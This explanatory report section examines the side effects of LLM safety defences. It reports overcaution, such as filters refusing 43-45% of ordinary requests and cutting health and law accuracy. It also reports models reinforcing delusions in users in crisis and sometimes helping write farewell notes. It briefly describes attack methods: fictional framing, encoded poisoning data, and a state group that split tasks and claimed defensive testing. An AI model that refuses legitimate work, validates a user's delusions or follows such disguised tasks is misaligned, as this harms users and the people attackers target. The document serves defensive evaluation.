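Zhang and colleagues say that simple rules such as the perplexity filter are often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because they hardly affect accuracy or cost. Their own refusal figures are strong evidence against this, because the filter refused 43% to 45% of ordinary requests on all six models and stopped almost no additional unsafe ones. It was designed to catch gibberish, and the unsafe prompts in this test were in plain English, so it had little chance to help. Its perplexity limit was probably much too strict, since Boreiko and colleagues set theirs to reject only 0.1% of normal text.

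The study used plain unsafe prompts, so it can't show how well these defences protect against a skilled attacker, but it does show how they affect ordinary users. With LlamaGuard, a small Llama model's accuracy fell from 53% to 15% on health questions and from 31% to 9% on law questions, while its mathematics score didn't change. Self-Defend cut a Mistral model's score on school mathematics from 55% to 1%. SmoothLLM increased the Llama model's response time and energy use by more than 400%, so a two-second answer would take over ten seconds.

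People with medical or legal questions would lose more than people solving equations, and everyone would wait longer. An attacker may lose very little, because they can switch to a less protected model. Large developers' own filters may have much smaller side effects, but outsiders often can't check because companies don't always publish the figures.

A developer may have assumed too strong an opponent if blocked requests rise but confirmed misuse doesn't fall, or if complaints come mainly from one profession. To find the cause, it can switch off one defence at a time in a test and count how many more harmful and harmless answers get through. If switching off a defence restores many harmless answers and lets through hardly any harmful ones, the developer should loosen that defence. If the defence still stops a serious attack, the developer should exempt vetted users from it instead.

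### Users whom neither test represents

A chatbot can do harm without an attacker. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports the death of a 29-year-old woman who had confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her case shows that someone in great danger can be using a system in a way that no misuse filter is built to detect, though it doesn't establish what the chatbot caused.

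OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common such conversations are:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

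The categories overlap, the figures describe signs rather than diagnoses, and OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events could change the figures considerably. But OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users. If the 2025 rates still applied, about 1.5 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 700,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

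A test based on average users would barely detect a model's failures with users who may be suicidal. In a random sample of 10,000 messages, about five would contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A model that handled all five terribly and everything else perfectly would score 99.95%.

A red team would miss harm to vulnerable users because it imitates attackers, who know what they want and try again after a refusal. A person who is losing touch with reality may never request anything forbidden, and the harmful reply may be one that agrees with them. Uplift is also the wrong measure, because the danger isn't that the person gains an ability. The usual countermeasures don't work either. Closing an account, which deters a criminal, could cut a desperate person off from the only place where they have asked for help. A red team would normally count a blunt refusal as a success, but it might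 be a failure for this person.

The two groups sometimes look alike. Someone in crisis may ask for a story about a suicide, and a jailbreaker may use the same fictional framing to get instructions. A filter that checks one message at a time can't easily distinguish them from each other or from a novelist. OpenAI acknowledges that the signs can be subtle, spread over many messages or hidden in otherwise ordinary conversation.

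Testers can correct this mistake by simulating users who resemble the people at risk, running long conversations, and having clinicians define a good reply. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in August 2026 with 157 simulated users, 77 model versions and more than 50,000 conversations. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They almost never encouraged suicide, but they were still willing to help with creative writing when details suggested that it was about the user's own death. In a few cases they helped write farewell notes.

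This large improvement came after developers began testing for users in crisis. OpenAI's own tests in October 2025 also showed improvement, with its updated model meeting the company's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm, up from 77%. But the clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models may not mean much.

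Safeguards outside the model can also assume too much about the user. OpenAI added a feature that connects people at risk of suicide with someone they trust. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that a person in crisis may find the feature difficult to set up. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a similar failure with younger users. Developers should test such features on tired, frightened and distracted people, or at least on people who don't already know where the settings are.

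### When harmless training weakens a safeguard

A customer can also damage a safeguard by accident. Many developers let businesses fine-tune a model on their own examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data could make models less likely to refuse dangerous requests, though the effect was smaller than with harmful data. A shop that trains a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries might therefore make it more likely to answer questions about poisons.

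*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in models that process sound. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings weakened their safeguards "with no adversary involved", and the weakness depended on the design of the component that encodes the audio. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for the effect. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of a reply and a small part of the network, so modest changes can undo it. A model may also drift back towards what it learned in its original training, which used far more text.

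A developer that screens customers' data only for visibly harmful content would miss two kinds of examples described in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). The first are harmless examples whose internal representation in the model resembles that of harmful ones. Earlier research selected such examples and found that training on them weakened the model's safeguards. The second are harmful examples that attackers encode so that each looks innocent. *DataShield* (2026) proposes filtering out examples that are likely to weaken safety, even if their content is harmless.

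Filtering helps, but the direct check is to repeat the safeguard tests after every round of fine-tuning. Suppose the original model complied with 1 harmful prompt in 1,000 and the customer's fine-tuned version complies with 1 in 100. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts would then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, up from 10%. The attacker is no stronger, so reviewers who looked only at attackers would miss the problem.

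### A review procedure

Developers can watch for all these errors with a few measurements. They should set the thresholds before seeing the results, for the same reason that a tester should fix a red team's budget in advance. The thresholds below are starting points for developers to adjust to their own products.

| What to monitor | How often | What should reopen the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a successful attack with the best tools outsiders can get | Every three months, and after the release of a much stronger open model | The price halves, or a model solves a test that was previously too hard |
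| Misuse reports and closed accounts | Every week | Someone outside the assumed group of opponents succeeds, or many accounts use the same jailbreak |
| Bounty submissions | As they arrive | Someone with less skill or time than the assumed opponent finds a universal jailbreak |
| Blocked harmless requests, by subject and profession | Every month | The rate doubles, or one group's rate is three times the average |
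| Harm among ordinary users | Serious cases at once, rates every month | A serious case in which every safeguard worked as designed |
| Refusals after fine-tuning | After every training run | A fall larger than chance would explain |

The three-month interval is based on how fast attackers' tools improve. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI measures progress by how long the cyber tasks that models can reliably complete would take a human. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 1.6-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in a year. A developer with an annual review could therefore spend months defending against a much weaker opponent than the one it faces.

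Prices can also give earlier warning than incident reports. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. The two statements aren't about quite the same thing, but they suggest a change can take weeks or months to show up in official reports.

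Monitoring ordinary users is harder because serious cases are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 0.05% of messages show such signs, as OpenAI estimates, a million messages would produce 450 correct flags and almost 10,000 false ones. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing conversations it has to review. A developer in that position needs more reviewers or a better detector. Until it has one or the other, it shouldn't be reassured by a low number of confirmed cases.

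Raw counts can also mislead. Blocked requests may rise because attackers are more active, the filter has become stricter, or the product has more users. Replaying the same sample of harmless requests every month shows whether the filter has become stricter. Random variation causes false alarms too. If misuse reports normally arrive independently at an average of four a month, ten or more will arrive by chance in about 0.8% of months. A developer tracking five such measurements would get a false alarm about once every two years, which is tolerable if reopening the assumption means a week of checking rather than an automatic shutdown.

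A developer can compare the adversary it assumed with the real ones in companies' threat reports, which describe misuse the companies have detected and stopped. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The group had split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that the work was defensive testing. This opponent was patient and well organised, and used the model mainly to save labour. Saving labour is useful even to states that already have experts, so a developer that left states out of its adversary model for that reason should reconsider.

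Some attackers in the NCSC's report ran open models and would not appear in any company's records. Others bought resold access and might appear only as the reseller. Users in crisis don't belong in a threat report. Threat reports are therefore more useful for disproving an assumption than for confirming it. One documented case of a state team using a model is enough reason to reconsider a decision to leave states out of the adversary model, but a year without such a case may only mean that the company didn't catch them.
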